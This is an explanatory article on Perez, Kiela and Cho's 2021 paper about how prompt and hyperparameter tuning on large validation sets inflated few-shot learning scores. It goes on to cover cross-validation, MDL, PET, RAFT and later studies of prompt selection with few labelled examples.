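# "True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021)

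## Few-shot learning and the problem of choosing a prompt

Few-shot learning means doing a new task after seeing only a handful of labelled examples, which are inputs paired with their correct answers. In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model that seemed able to do this for a wide range of tasks. A user put some worked examples into the prompt, the text given to the model, and the model continued it with an answer to a new case. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argued that such results overstated how good language models were at few-shot learning. Researchers had used many additional labelled examples to choose the wording of the prompt and the settings of their methods, which someone with only a handful could not have done.

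When the paper was written, Ethan Perez was working on a doctorate at New York University, where Kyunghyun Cho taught, and Douwe Kiela was at Facebook AI Research. Cho and Kiela advised Perez on his 2022 dissertation in the university's Department of Computer Science, *Finding and Fixing Undesirable Behaviors in Pretrained Language Models*. The NYU Center for Data Science's page *Kyunghyun Cho* lists Cho as professor of computer science and data science. OpenAI gave the three access to GPT-3, and Benjamin Mann and Gretchen Krueger, who had both worked on GPT-3, commented on the paper. It appeared at NeurIPS 2021, one of the main machine learning conferences.

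### How GPT-3 does a task from examples in its prompt

Given any text, a language model of this type computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, of which GPT-3 has 175 billion, so that the tokens that actually come next tend to get high probabilities. Researchers had usually applied such a model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means adjusting its parameters further by training it on thousands or hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of that task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) left the parameters unchanged and specified the task entirely in text.

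Word-in-Context (WiC) tests whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, such as "board" in "room and board" and in a sentence about nailing boards across windows. A demonstration using this example consists of the two sentences, a question about the word, and the answer "no". Brown and colleagues placed 32 such demonstrations one after another, then added a new pair of sentences with its question and left the answer blank. The model's answer is whichever of "yes" and "no" has the higher probability in the blank. Each new question starts from the same parameters, and nothing carries over from earlier questions.

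Brown and colleagues call this in-context learning. They usually gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as fit in its 2,048-token context window. The term does not specify whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognises one already seen in training.

A prompt is a template, written by a person, that turns a task's examples into text for the model to continue. Perez and colleagues list four for WiC. One asks whether the word is "used in the same way", another whether it has "the same meaning in both sentences", and a third asks about a "similar sense". The fourth imitates a dictionary, with sense numbers in place of yes and no. A person would see the same problem in all four, but the model receives a different string of tokens each time and assigns different probabilities to what follows, depending on what similar text its training data contained. Nobody can tell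 by reading the templates which will score best. Perez and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found differences even between prompts that differed by a single comma.

Order matters for a similar reason. GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so swapping two demonstrations changes the context for everything after them. Someone must also choose the hyperparameters, which are settings of the method fixed beforehand. For in-context learning, these include the number of demonstrations and the rule for turning probabilities into an answer; for fine-tuning methods, they include when training stops.

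These choices also interact, so a prompt that works well for one model and number of examples can work badly for another. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Brown and colleagues recast the task as filling in a blank. With 15 demonstrations in that format, GPT-3 scored 86.4%, ten points above its score on the plain passage with no demonstrations. With one demonstration, it scored 72.5%, below its plain-passage score. But the 15-demonstration format lowered the score of the smallest model in the same family by about 20 points.

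### What OpenAI chose on validation data

Researchers normally make such choices using validation examples, which are labelled examples kept out of training and used to compare prompts, settings or methods. They then compute the final score on test examples, which should play no part in any choice. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues call the validation examples a "development set" and are fairly open about what they used it to decide.

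The clearest case is the number of demonstrations. More demonstrations usually helped, but not always, so when a task had separate development and test sets, the team tried a few numbers on the development set and used the best one on the test set.

They also adjusted how they scored multiple-choice questions. For most tasks they compared the per-token probability of each candidate answer, to correct for length. On ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, three datasets of exam-style questions, they instead divided each answer's probability given the question by its probability after only "Answer:" or "A:", to correct for answers that are likely whatever the question. They used this method on those three datasets because it gave better results on the development set.

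Brown and colleagues report less about how they chose the wording of their prompts. GPT-3 scored 49.4% on WiC, no better than guessing, and they write that they tried "a number of different phrasings and formulations" without success. They do not state which data they tried them on. Perez and colleagues describe the GPT-3 team as having varied both phrasings and numbers of examples to improve validation accuracy. Brown and colleagues say explicitly that they did this with the number of examples. Their remark about WiC suggests that they may also have done it with phrasings, but the search failed on that task, so it produced none of their published successes.

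Two other practices can be mistaken for tuning. For most tasks, the team drew a new random set of demonstrations from the training set for each test question. This uses many labelled examples over a whole test, but it averages over sets of demonstrations rather than picking the best one. Where a test set was private, the team mostly reported development scores. That is a choice about reporting, but a development score no longer measures performance on unseen examples once anyone has used the development set to choose a setting.

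### Three settings under one name

By 2021 "few-shot learning" covered work that allowed itself very different amounts of data. To separate the cases, Perez and colleagues begin from a broad notion of a learning algorithm, written $\mathcal{A}$, which takes in everything a researcher decides: the model's architecture, the hyperparameters and the prompt. The aim is to find the algorithm with the lowest expected loss,

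$$\mathrm{EL}(\mathcal{A},R)=\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}},D_{\text{val}}}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{A}(D_{\text{train}},R);\,D_{\text{val}}\big)\Big].$$

Here $D_{\text{train}}$ is the set of examples to learn from, $D_{\text{val}}$ is a set of unseen examples, and $R$ stands for random factors such as the order of the examples. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as predictions get worse. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over all the training and validation sets that the task could supply. This average can only be estimated, and choosing among algorithms by such an estimate is called model selection. The three settings differ in the data available for the estimate.

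- **Multi-distribution few-shot learning** allows data from other tasks. The researcher trains or chooses the method on many small datasets, each from a different task, and then applies it to a few examples of the new one. This is the older, traditional meaning of the term.
- **Tuned few-shot learning** allows only the task itself, but with a large validation set. The model learns from a few examples, while the researcher picks the prompt or hyperparameters on many more. Perez and colleagues place GPT-3 here, along with ADAPET, a fine-tuning method whose developers chose its prompt and stopping point by validation performance.
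- **True few-shot learning** allows the few given examples and no other labelled data, for selection as well as for learning.

Scores from different settings are not comparable, and Perez and colleagues point to published comparisons that had mixed them.

### The argument

The case against the published scores goes in three steps.

1. Validation examples are labelled data, and researchers must count them. A method that learns from 32 examples and owes its prompt to 1,000 others has used 1,032.
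2. Without validation examples, standard methods of model selection recover little of the benefit of tuning.
3. Published scores therefore overstate what someone with only a few examples would get.

Perez and colleagues would count every example that influenced any decision about a few-shot method, including the choice of training objective and architecture. Someone with 1,000 validation examples could train on them instead, so they hold that a tuned few-shot method should be compared with ordinary supervised learning on the same total number of examples. This counting rule is easy to apply to a search over prompts, but much harder to apply to what a research group has learned from years of work on the same benchmarks.

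The argument against the published scores depends mainly on the claim about prompt selection. If five examples were enough to find the best prompt (the candidate with the highest accuracy on held-out examples), a large validation set would only be a convenience, and the published scores would still be valid. Perez and colleagues had to test this by experiment, and found that selecting a prompt with five examples closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. The argument also requires that tuning helped produce each score in question. For GPT-3, the number of demonstrations and the scoring rule were tuned, but it is uncertain whether the wording was.

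The difficulty is unsurprising, because scores on a few examples are noisy. Brown and colleagues describe even their results on the development set for the third round of ANLI (a test of whether one sentence follows from another) as noisy, because the set has "only 1500 examples"; they put the standard deviation of a score on it at 1.2 percentage points. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so five examples of similar difficulty would give one of about 21 points. Two prompts tested on the same five examples share some of that error, so comparing them is easier than this figure suggests, but the differences that matter between prompts are often just a few points.

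### Two ways to select with only a few examples

Someone without validation examples can still make the training examples do double duty: hide some, predict them from the others, and see how well each candidate prompt does. Perez and colleagues tested two standard versions of this idea. Cross-validation (CV) holds out each part of the data in turn and predicts it from all the rest:

$$\mathrm{CV}(\mathcal{A},R,F)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{A}(D_{\neg k},R);\,D_k\big)$$

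Minimum description length (MDL) predicts each part from only those that came before it:

$$\mathrm{MDL}(\mathcal{A},R,F)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{A}(D_{<k},R);\,D_k\big)$$

$F$ is a random division of the training examples into $K$ equal folds, and $D_k$ is the $k$-th fold. The subscript $\neg k$ means every fold except the $k$-th, and $<k$ means the folds before it. Both formulas average the losses on the $K$ folds. $\mathcal{A}$, $R$ and $\mathcal{L}$ are as before. In the prompt experiments, each candidate $\mathcal{A}$ is one prompt and each fold holds one example, so $K$ equals $N$, the number of training examples. The researcher chooses the candidate with the lowest criterion value.

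The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label, $-\log p(y\mid x)$ for an input $x$ with label $y$. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Accuracy would be of little use here because five examples allow only six different scores, so prompts would often tie.

The name "description length" comes from data compression. An efficient code spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on a label of probability $p$, so the sum of the losses in MDL, with logarithms to base 2, is the length of the message needed to send all the labels, one by one, to a receiver who has the inputs and the same model. A prompt that allows a shorter message has captured more of the regularity in the labels, and better compression implies better prediction of new cases. (The formula above takes the average in place of the sum, which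 does not alter the ranking of prompts.)

MDL also takes less compute than CV. GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so a single pass over all $N$ examples yields the probability of each label given the examples before it. CV takes $N$ passes because each example must come last once, after the other $N-1$.

The two can disagree, as a small invented case with three training examples in one fixed order and natural logarithms makes plain.

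| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right label with no earlier example | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| With one earlier example | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| With two earlier examples | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| **MDL** | **0.842** | **0.707** |
| Probability of each right label, given the other two examples | 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
| **CV** | **0.364** | **0.511** |

For prompt A, the three MDL losses are 1.609, 0.693 and 0.223, which average 0.842. For prompt B, they are 0.916, 0.693 and 0.511, which average 0.707. Lower loss is better, so a researcher using MDL would choose B. The three CV losses for A are 0.357, 0.511 and 0.223, which average 0.364, while all three for B are 0.511. The same researcher would choose A if they used CV.

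Both calculations are correct, but the criteria measure different things. MDL gives equal weight to the predictions made after zero, one and two examples. Prompt A does badly with no examples, and that single prediction accounts for nearly two thirds of its total loss. Without it, A has a lower loss than B, 0.458 to 0.602. CV scores each prompt only with the largest number of examples it can use, here two, where A is strong. MDL therefore favours a prompt that does tolerably even without examples, while CV favours one that works well once the model has seen them.

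The relation becomes exact when the researcher averages over every possible order of the examples, as Perez and colleagues did with the 120 orders of five. CV is then the average loss at the last position, and MDL the average over all positions. They also tried a compromise that weights each position by an exponential function of the number of earlier examples. (The weight they print, proportional to $\exp(-\beta n)$ for $n$ earlier examples, moves towards the smallest number as $\beta$ grows. It needs a plus sign to approach CV, as they intend.)

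A person with three labelled examples will normally put all three into the prompt, so they need to know how accurate the model is after three examples. CV comes closer to measuring this than MDL, since it tests each prompt after two. But CV's choice of A is still based on only three labels, and a fourth could reverse it. If A gave the right label a probability of 0.2 and B gave it 0.6, A's average loss would rise to 0.675 while B's stayed at 0.511.

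## What the experiments found and what the gap measures

Perez and colleagues ran their main experiment on LAMA, a benchmark that tests whether a language model can recall facts. Each fact links a subject to an object by a relation, as "born in" links Dante to Florence. The model receives an unfinished sentence such as "The birthplace of Dante was" and scores a point if the token it ranks first, out of about 20,000 candidates, is a correct answer. The experiment covered 41 relations and left out facts that can be guessed from the subject's name, such as the maker of the Apple Watch. The nine models ranged from DistilGPT-2, with 82 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion.

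Each relation had 12 candidate prompts on average. One was handwritten, and the others came from Wikipedia sentences or from paraphrases made by translating a prompt into another language and back. For each relation, the researchers took five labelled examples, arranged them in all 120 orders, and put a test example at the end of each. They computed a prompt's CV, MDL and test accuracy from the same 120 passes through the model. They repeated the procedure with five different training sets.

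Perez, Kiela and Cho compared the prompts that CV and MDL chose with the best prompt and with the average accuracy of all the candidates, which is the expected result of choosing at random. CV and MDL closed 20 to 40% of the gap between the average and the best prompt, but remained 5 to 7 percentage points below the best. The full gap was therefore roughly eight or nine points, of which selection recovered two or three. For GPT-3 175B, CV found the best prompt 21% of the time, against 9% by chance. A smaller model with its best prompt often outscored a larger one using a prompt chosen by CV or MDL, so tuning the prompt could raise a score as much as moving to a larger model.

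### The risk of choosing badly

The gain of two or three points was not dependable. For most models up to 6.7 billion parameters, CV picked a better-than-average prompt about 56% of the time and MDL about 55%. At every model size, the chosen prompt had roughly a 27% chance of scoring at least 13 points lower than an average one. With GPT-3 175B, CV beat the average prompt only half the time, and in 5% of cases its choice scored at least 40 points lower.

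Perez and colleagues conclude that reliable selection gets harder as models grow. They suggest that larger models can draw more complicated boundaries between answers, which take more examples to check. But the larger models' heavier losses could have a simpler cause. These models generally scored higher on LAMA, so they had more accuracy to lose. A model that averages 50% can lose 40 points, which is impossible for one that averages 20%. The rate of finding the best prompt avoids this problem, and it was also poor for the largest models. However, that rate counts choosing a prompt that is almost as good as a complete miss, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy the user lost.

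### Attempts to improve the choice

The researchers tried several remedies, none of which clearly worked. For GPT-3 175B, they penalised prompts whose CV loss varied a lot between orders of the examples:

$$\mathrm{CV}_\alpha(\mathcal{A})=\mathbb{E}_{R,F}[\mathrm{CV}(\mathcal{A},R,F)]+\alpha\sqrt{\mathbb{V}_{R,F}[\mathrm{CV}(\mathcal{A},R,F)]}$$

The first term is the average loss and the square root is its standard deviation, so a larger $\alpha$ penalizes variation in the loss more heavily. With $\alpha=2$, the chosen prompt beat the average 51% of the time, compared with 50% with no penalty. Such a small difference is unsurprising, because the penalty measures variation between orders of the same five examples. A prompt that happens to suit five unrepresentative examples may suit them in every order.

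Perez and colleagues found no consistent improvement from adding labelled examples, though this should have helped. They tested the seven models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, raising the number of examples in steps from 5 to 40, close to the most that would fit in the context window. More computation also helped little. With GPT-3 6.7B, results levelled off after one pass for MDL and one pass per example for CV.

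In the appendices, Perez and colleagues tested other criteria for choosing prompts. One was a Bayesian form of CV that gives more weight to orders in which the model predicts the training labels well. Another scored the probability of the whole example, including the question. All of them led to prompts with close to average accuracy.

### Classification and fine-tuning

Three classification tasks gave similar results with three or four handwritten prompts each. RTE and CommitmentBank (CB) test whether one text supports or contradicts another, and WiC is the word-sense task. With CV, GPT-3 175B had a 20% chance of losing 15 points on CB. Depending on the model, CV beat the average prompt in 1 to 83% of cases on CB and 38 to 82% on WiC. The WiC figures are weak evidence because even the best prompts scored only a few points above guessing.

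The same difficulty appeared with hyperparameters. ADAPET fine-tunes a language model on 32 labelled examples, partly by hiding words and training the model to restore them. Perez and colleagues used CV and MDL to choose when to stop training and what share of words to hide, from four options each, giving 16 combinations. They tested this on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks, with four different training sets.

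| Choice of settings | Average SuperGLUE score | Standard deviation across training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best on validation examples | 77.2 | 0.9 |
| Mean of all 16 combinations | 73.9 | 1.2 |
| MDL | 73.4 | 2.8 |
| CV | 73.0 | 2.1 |
| Worst on validation examples | 69.4 | 1.5 |

CV and MDL did no better than choosing settings at random. They may not have done worse either, since the differences from the average are smaller than the spread between training sets. On MultiRC, a reading test, the model answered 39.7% of questions perfectly with the settings MDL chose, which is closer to the result for the worst settings (38.5%) than to the average (44.2%).

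Perez and colleagues add that ADAPET, with its settings chosen this way, falls behind the earlier methods PET and iPET, at 74.1 and 76.8. Those are published figures, which they did not rerun under the same rule, and they come without a measure of spread. PET's lead over ADAPET with MDL is 0.7 points, well within ADAPET's own variation. The comparison supports the view that tuning can create an appearance of progress, but it cannot settle which method is better. (PET's developers later answered with tests of their own.)

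A preliminary experiment suggests that scarce data may not be the only problem. On two tasks, CV needed more than 2,000 to 3,000 examples to choose better-than-average settings for ADAPET, and on a third, BoolQ, its choices were no better than average even with 9,000. Perez and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning is erratic. They retrained the model after choosing the settings, and the new run could turn out differently from the runs CV had scored.

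### What a handful of examples can distinguish

For prompts, sampling error explains much of the failure. If a model's true accuracy is $p$, the standard error of its accuracy on $n$ independent examples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Near 50% accuracy, this is about 22 points with 5 examples and 1.6 points with 1,000.

Prompts with similar accuracy are hard to rank, even when they are tested on the same examples. Suppose one prompt is five percentage points more accurate than another, and exactly one of the two gives the right answer on 20% of examples. The standard error of the measured difference is then about 20 points with 5 examples and 7 points with 40. Reducing it to 2.5 points, half the true difference, takes more than 300 examples. So it makes sense that 40 examples were not enough for reliable selection.

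The results did not improve between 5 and 40 examples, and sampling error does not explain why. One possible reason is that CV and MDL select prompts by log loss, while the experiment judges them by accuracy. The two measures can favour different prompts, because one prompt may rank the right answer first more often while another gives it a higher probability on average. Part of the gap may therefore come from the choice of criterion, and more labelled examples would not remove that part.

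### Luck in the best prompt's score

The best prompt on LAMA was the one with the highest accuracy on the 120 test examples, and that accuracy is its reported score. No selection method could have scored higher on those examples. CV and MDL chose prompts without seeing the test examples, so their scores do not benefit from luck in the same way. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that using labelled data to choose a prompt biases the score on that data, even if the model is never trained on it.

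A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, can bound the size of the effect. If 12 prompts were all exactly 40% accurate and each was scored on 120 test examples, the standard error of each score would be about 4.5 points. If the errors were independent, the highest score would on average be 1.63 standard errors, or about 7 points, above the true value. The top-scoring prompt would appear to be about 47% accurate, although it was no better than the others. Averaging over 41 relations would not remove this error, because choosing the highest score biases the result upward for every relation.

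Seven points is as large as the whole reported shortfall of CV and MDL, but it is an upper bound on the effect of luck. Facts that are hard to recall lower every prompt's score without changing the ranking, and a prompt that scores highest is often actually better. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much a model's answers change when someone rewrites its instructions. With the variation they found, luck would account for roughly 2 to 5 points for 12 equally good prompts and 120 examples. The LAMA prompts may have differed more than those rewrites.

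If luck added three points to the best prompt's score, an apparent gap of 8.6 points would really be 5.6, and a CV gain of 2.6 points over the average would close 46% of the gap instead of 30%. The results on the risk of choosing a bad prompt are more reliable evidence, because they compare the chosen prompt with the average and don't involve the best prompt. Losses of 13 points are also too large to be mostly noise in a test of 120 examples, so the prompts really did differ, and CV and MDL often picked poor ones.

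### Which scores were overestimated

Someone estimating how much a large validation set would improve their prompt should subtract this luck, because it will not recur on new examples. But if researchers used the same examples to choose a method and report its score, the luck is part of the reason the published score is too high, so an estimate of that error should include it.

ADAPET gives the most direct estimate of the gap. Its developers published an average score of 77.3, using tuned settings. In the rerun, the best settings averaged 77.2, and settings chosen with CV or MDL averaged about 73, so someone with only 32 labelled examples could expect to score about four points below the published result.

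Perez and colleagues did not remeasure GPT-3's published benchmark scores with the wording, the number of demonstrations and the scoring rule all chosen from a few examples. They tested RTE, CB and WiC, which also appear in the GPT-3 paper, but the setups differed. On WiC, for example, OpenAI used 32 demonstrations and Perez and colleagues used five. They conclude in their abstract that earlier work "significantly overestimated" the ability of language models to learn from few examples. In their introduction they write only that it "may have greatly overestimated" this ability, which fits the evidence on GPT-3 better. The experiments show that a user with five examples would struggle to find a good prompt, but not how many points of GPT-3's published scores came from tuning.

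### Small labelled sets in 2026

Newer models often follow a written instruction without demonstrations, and programs now write and test prompts automatically, but small sets of labelled examples still give misleading scores. In a pre-registered experiment, Hu and Tang had Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters rewrite their own instructions. Each round produced four candidates, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher. With 16 examples for selection, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those examples than on 600 held-out ones. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

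The larger set also produced a better prompt on some tasks but not on others. On TREC, a question classification task, the real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the larger set made no clear difference.

Hu and Tang also tested a more recent model, Qwen3.5-4B. In some runs the model rewrote an already competent instruction. In others they used GEPA, a program that revises prompts based on the model's mistakes. Banking77 is a test of sorting bank customers' queries. These are the gains, in percentage points, with 16 examples for selection.

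| Method and task | Gain on the 16 examples | Gain on held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a competent instruction, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Rewriting a competent instruction, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

GEPA's real gains did not grow with a larger validation set, even in longer runs. The closest parallel to the LAMA experiment is the test of MIPROv2, a program that searches a largely fixed list of candidate instructions. On TREC, MIPROv2 gained 11.4 points with 256 validation examples and 5.8 with 16. The difference of 5.6 points is similar to the shortfall on LAMA, but here a lucky choice of instructions cannot inflate it, because the final scores come from examples that were not used to make the choice.

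*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) provides a particularly clear case. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat with different roles judged whether evidence supported a claim, and a program rewrote their prompts. Two of the rewritten sets of prompts tied on the 24 development examples, with 16 correct each. On 120 held-out examples, one got 71 right and the other 61, a difference of more than 8 percentage points. With 24 examples, the standard error at this accuracy is nearly 10 points, so two sets that differ this much could easily tie. The size of the difference is also uncertain. Repeated runs of the original prompts varied by about 3.3 points, and Ji calls the prompt search exploratory.

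Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, chose prompts for Qwen3-30B-A3B on data from 30 users and tested them on 200 others. Across nine variants of the method, accuracy at sorting news articles was on average 9.4 percentage points lower in the test than in validation. The variant with the highest validation score ranked in the middle on the test. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.47, which is not statistically significant with nine variants. This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the validation questions came from users' past records and the test questions were separate benchmark items, so the test may have been harder. The nine test scores also lay within 3.5 points of one another, so there was little difference between the variants to rank.

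Other results range from mild to severe. In *SPLICE* (2026), a prompt search on a film-review task raised the validation score from 54.0 to 59.9%, but the test score only from 56.2 to 56.3%. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts that GEPA had optimised on 30 examples scored 34.0%, against 62.4% for the prompt it started from. That test had only 50 questions, but the loss is too large for the small sample to explain. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 rewritten prompts gained an average of 7.9 points in validation and 5.2 on the test, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. Of the 12 that had improved in validation, nine also improved on the test and three got worse.

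## Ways to manage without validation examples

Perez and colleagues showed that CV and MDL recover little of the benefit of tuning when only a handful of labelled examples are available. Some researchers have since looked for more reliable ways to choose a prompt or setting, while others combine many prompts or settings instead of choosing one.

### PET and the use of several prompts

The most direct reply is *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* (Schick and Schütze, 2022), by the developers of PET (pattern-exploiting training). It accepts that the usual criteria cannot reliably identify the best prompt, but argues that PET does well without identifying it. The method has four steps.

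1. A person writes several prompts that turn an input into text with a blank, and picks a word for each label. A film review might end with "It was ___", where "great" stands for positive and "terrible" for negative.
2. For each prompt, the researcher fine-tunes a separate copy of a language model on the labelled examples, which raises the probability of the right word in the blank.
3. The fine-tuned models jointly label a larger set of unlabelled texts.
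4. The researcher trains a final classifier on those texts and labels. This classifier needs no prompt.

Schick and Schütze tested PET on news articles, Yelp reviews and questions from Yahoo. They wrote 23 prompts for each task and drew five training sets of 10 labelled examples and five of 100, along with 1,000 unlabelled texts. Fine-tuning on so little data sometimes fails, so they restarted any run that fitted the training examples badly or gave every text the same label, both of which they could check without extra labelled examples.

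PET consistently scored higher than even the best single prompt, which a user could not have identified without test labels. Its accuracy hardly changed when Schick and Schütze added useless prompts made of random tokens to three good ones, even once these made up more than half of the total. Four good prompts did almost as well as all 23.

However, the comparison with the best single prompt favours PET, because only PET's final classifier learned from the 1,000 unlabelled texts. Even with one prompt, PET scored well above the average single-prompt model, so part of its advantage comes from the extra text and not from combining prompts.

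A fairer test would give the best prompt the same unlabelled text. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021) ran such a test in *FewNLU* with iPET, which repeats PET's labelling and training in rounds. After three rounds on RTE, accuracy was 83.1% when only the best prompt's models labelled the text and 71.5% when the models for all the prompts did. On WiC the figures were 63.4% and 59.7%, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. The prompts differ a great deal on RTE, where accuracy with fixed settings ranged from 61% to 80% across the five they tried. Combining prompts protects a user who cannot tell which one is best, but a user who can may do better with that prompt alone.

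### PET on real tasks

Schick and Schütze then tried PET on *RAFT*, a benchmark designed for true few-shot learning. Alex, Lifland and colleagues built it from 11 text classification tasks that somebody needed done, such as finding reports of adverse drug effects and spotting unfair terms of service. Each task has no validation set and 50 labelled examples, about as many as users of one classification tool were willing to label. Perez commented on early versions of the benchmark, and Kiela gave advice.

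The organisers keep the test labels private and score submissions once a week, to limit what anyone can learn from repeated attempts. They still rely partly on trust, because the labels for nine of the 11 datasets are public elsewhere.

The scores below are F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the classes and multiplied by 100. The human scores come from non-expert crowd workers.

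| Task | PET | GPT-3 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average of all 11 tasks** | **69.6** | **62.7** | **73.5** |
| Bank customers' queries (77 categories) | 59.3 | 29.9 | 60.7 |
| Reading level of news articles | 64.6 | 43.1 | 64.6 |
| Harms mentioned in research impact statements | 85.7 | 67.9 | 85.7 |
| Adverse drug effects | 82.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 |
| Court rulings that overturn a precedent | 90.8 | 93.7 | 91.7 |
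| Hate speech on Twitter | 48.3 | 52.6 | 72.2 |

Alex and colleagues also did without a validation set for GPT-3, choosing its instructions and number of demonstrations by leave-one-out cross-validation on the 50 examples. Even so, PET's seven-point lead is not a reliable measure of how well it handles prompts. The lead comes entirely from the first four tasks in the table; on the other seven, GPT-3 averaged about a point more. GPT-3's context window was a handicap on some of the first four, since long articles had to be cut short and a list of 77 categories left less room for examples. PET learned from the examples by fine-tuning, so it did not have to fit them all into one prompt.

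Schick and Schütze report that PET came close to human performance on seven tasks. One of them, screening papers for a research review, is poor evidence because 49 of its 50 labelled examples had the same label, and PET outscored the crowd workers by giving that label to every paper.

### What PET still needs

On RAFT, PET's final classifier trained on the unlabelled test texts. The rules allow this, and it suits someone with a fixed set of documents to sort, but not someone who must classify new texts as they arrive. On their three earlier datasets, Schick and Schütze also tried replacing the real unlabelled text with thousands of texts written by GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller relative of GPT-3, to resemble the training examples. This changed accuracy by no more than one point in all but one case.

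PET also depended on labelled data from other tasks. Schick and Schütze had learned from the three earlier datasets that prompts phrased as questions work best, that four prompts are enough, and which learning rates are safe. They used these choices for RAFT. This makes the result close to multi-distribution few-shot learning, and Perez and colleagues would count those labels. But a later user can reuse the same defaults without labelling more data, and the RAFT scores are evidence that these defaults transfer to new tasks.

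PET therefore avoids the selection problem without solving it. Its developers acknowledge that a user cannot know in advance how well it will work on a given task. The user would still need labelled examples to choose between PET and another method, or to judge whether PET is accurate enough to use.

### Splitting the examples differently

Zheng and colleagues tried to improve selection itself. Their method, Multi-Splits, randomly splits the labelled examples in half, trains on one half and validates on the other. It repeats this with new random splits and picks the setting with the best average validation score. With 64 examples, each run trains on 32 and validates on 32. Four-fold CV trains on 48 and validates on 16, so each of its validation scores is noisier.

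They compared the two with a version of MDL on seven SuperGLUE tasks. In each case they fine-tuned the DeBERTa model with prompts, and selected the prompt, learning rate and length of training. The rank correlation below is between the settings' validation and test scores.

| Method | Test score, 64 examples | Rank correlation, 64 examples | Test score, 32 examples | Rank correlation, 32 examples |
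|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Splits | 79.0 | 0.72 | 73.6 | 0.57 |
| CV | 78.7 | 0.44 | 74.6 | 0.31 |
| MDL | 77.0 | 0.37 | 69.8 | 0.24 |

Multi-Splits ranked the settings much better than CV, but this made little difference to the final score. With 64 examples it scored only 0.3 points higher than CV, while scores on single tasks typically varied by one to five points between runs. CV scored a point higher with 32 examples, although Zheng and colleagues write that the number of examples did not affect their conclusion.

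The test scores are also hard to interpret, because they come from the models trained during selection, and CV's models had 50% more training examples than Multi-Splits' models. The correlations are better evidence about selection, and they favour Multi-Splits at both sizes. But a correlation covers every setting, while a user only needs the best one. On BoolQ, CV's correlation was about zero, but the setting it chose was still as accurate as the one Multi-Splits chose.

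Leave-one-out CV, which holds out a single example at a time, did worst. On RTE, the setting it chose scored 63.9%, against 79.4% for Multi-Splits, and its scores correlated negatively with the test scores. Perez and colleagues had used the same one-example folds to choose prompts, so a different split might have helped them. But they were choosing prompts for models they did not fine-tune, a case Zheng and colleagues did not test. Zheng and colleagues also compared the methods only with one another, so their results don't show how much of the gap between an average setting and the best one any method closed.

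They compared PET and ADAPET under the same selection rule, which Perez and colleagues had not done. With ALBERT as the underlying model, ADAPET scored 74.4 and PET 70.7. With the larger DeBERTa, both scored 79.0. PET did not come out ahead with either model, although the comparison by Perez and colleagues had suggested it might under fair selection.

Zheng and colleagues also conclude that earlier evaluations generally overestimated few-shot methods on RTE and on COPA, a test of cause and effect. Their figures support this only for COPA, where all six methods scored lower than before and PET fell from 95.0 to 81.8. On RTE, three methods scored higher and three lower, and on WiC, five of the six scored higher.

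### Choosing prompts from unlabelled text

A user with few labelled examples often has plenty of unlabelled ones. True few-shot learning permits their use, since it excludes only further labelled data. Liao, Zheng and Yang (2022), in *Zero-Label Prompt Selection*, used them to choose among prompts written by people. Their method first discards the prompts with which the model is least confident, measured by the difference in probability between its first and second choice of answer. It then scores each possible label $y$ for each text $x$ by averaging over the $m$ remaining prompts $t_i$:

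$$s(x,y)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P(y\mid x,t_i)$$

The label with the highest score becomes the text's provisional label, and the method picks the prompt whose answers agree with these labels most often. This assumes that the prompts make different mistakes, so that their combined answer is usually better than any single prompt's answer.

Liao and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks with T0, a model already trained to follow prompts for many other tasks. The chosen prompts scored 63.5, compared with 60.7 for the average prompt. The gain shrank to half a point when they replaced 80% of the candidates with bad prompts.

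One example shows why choosing a prompt by its agreement with provisional labels can work better than using a few labelled examples. Nine prompts for RTE had test accuracies from 73.3% to 86.3%. The best and worst of them tied at 90.9% on a small labelled set. On the provisional labels, the best prompt had the highest agreement, at 94.9%, and the worst had 82.0%. However, the runner-up had 94.6% agreement and was four points less accurate on the test, so the method only narrowly avoided a worse choice.

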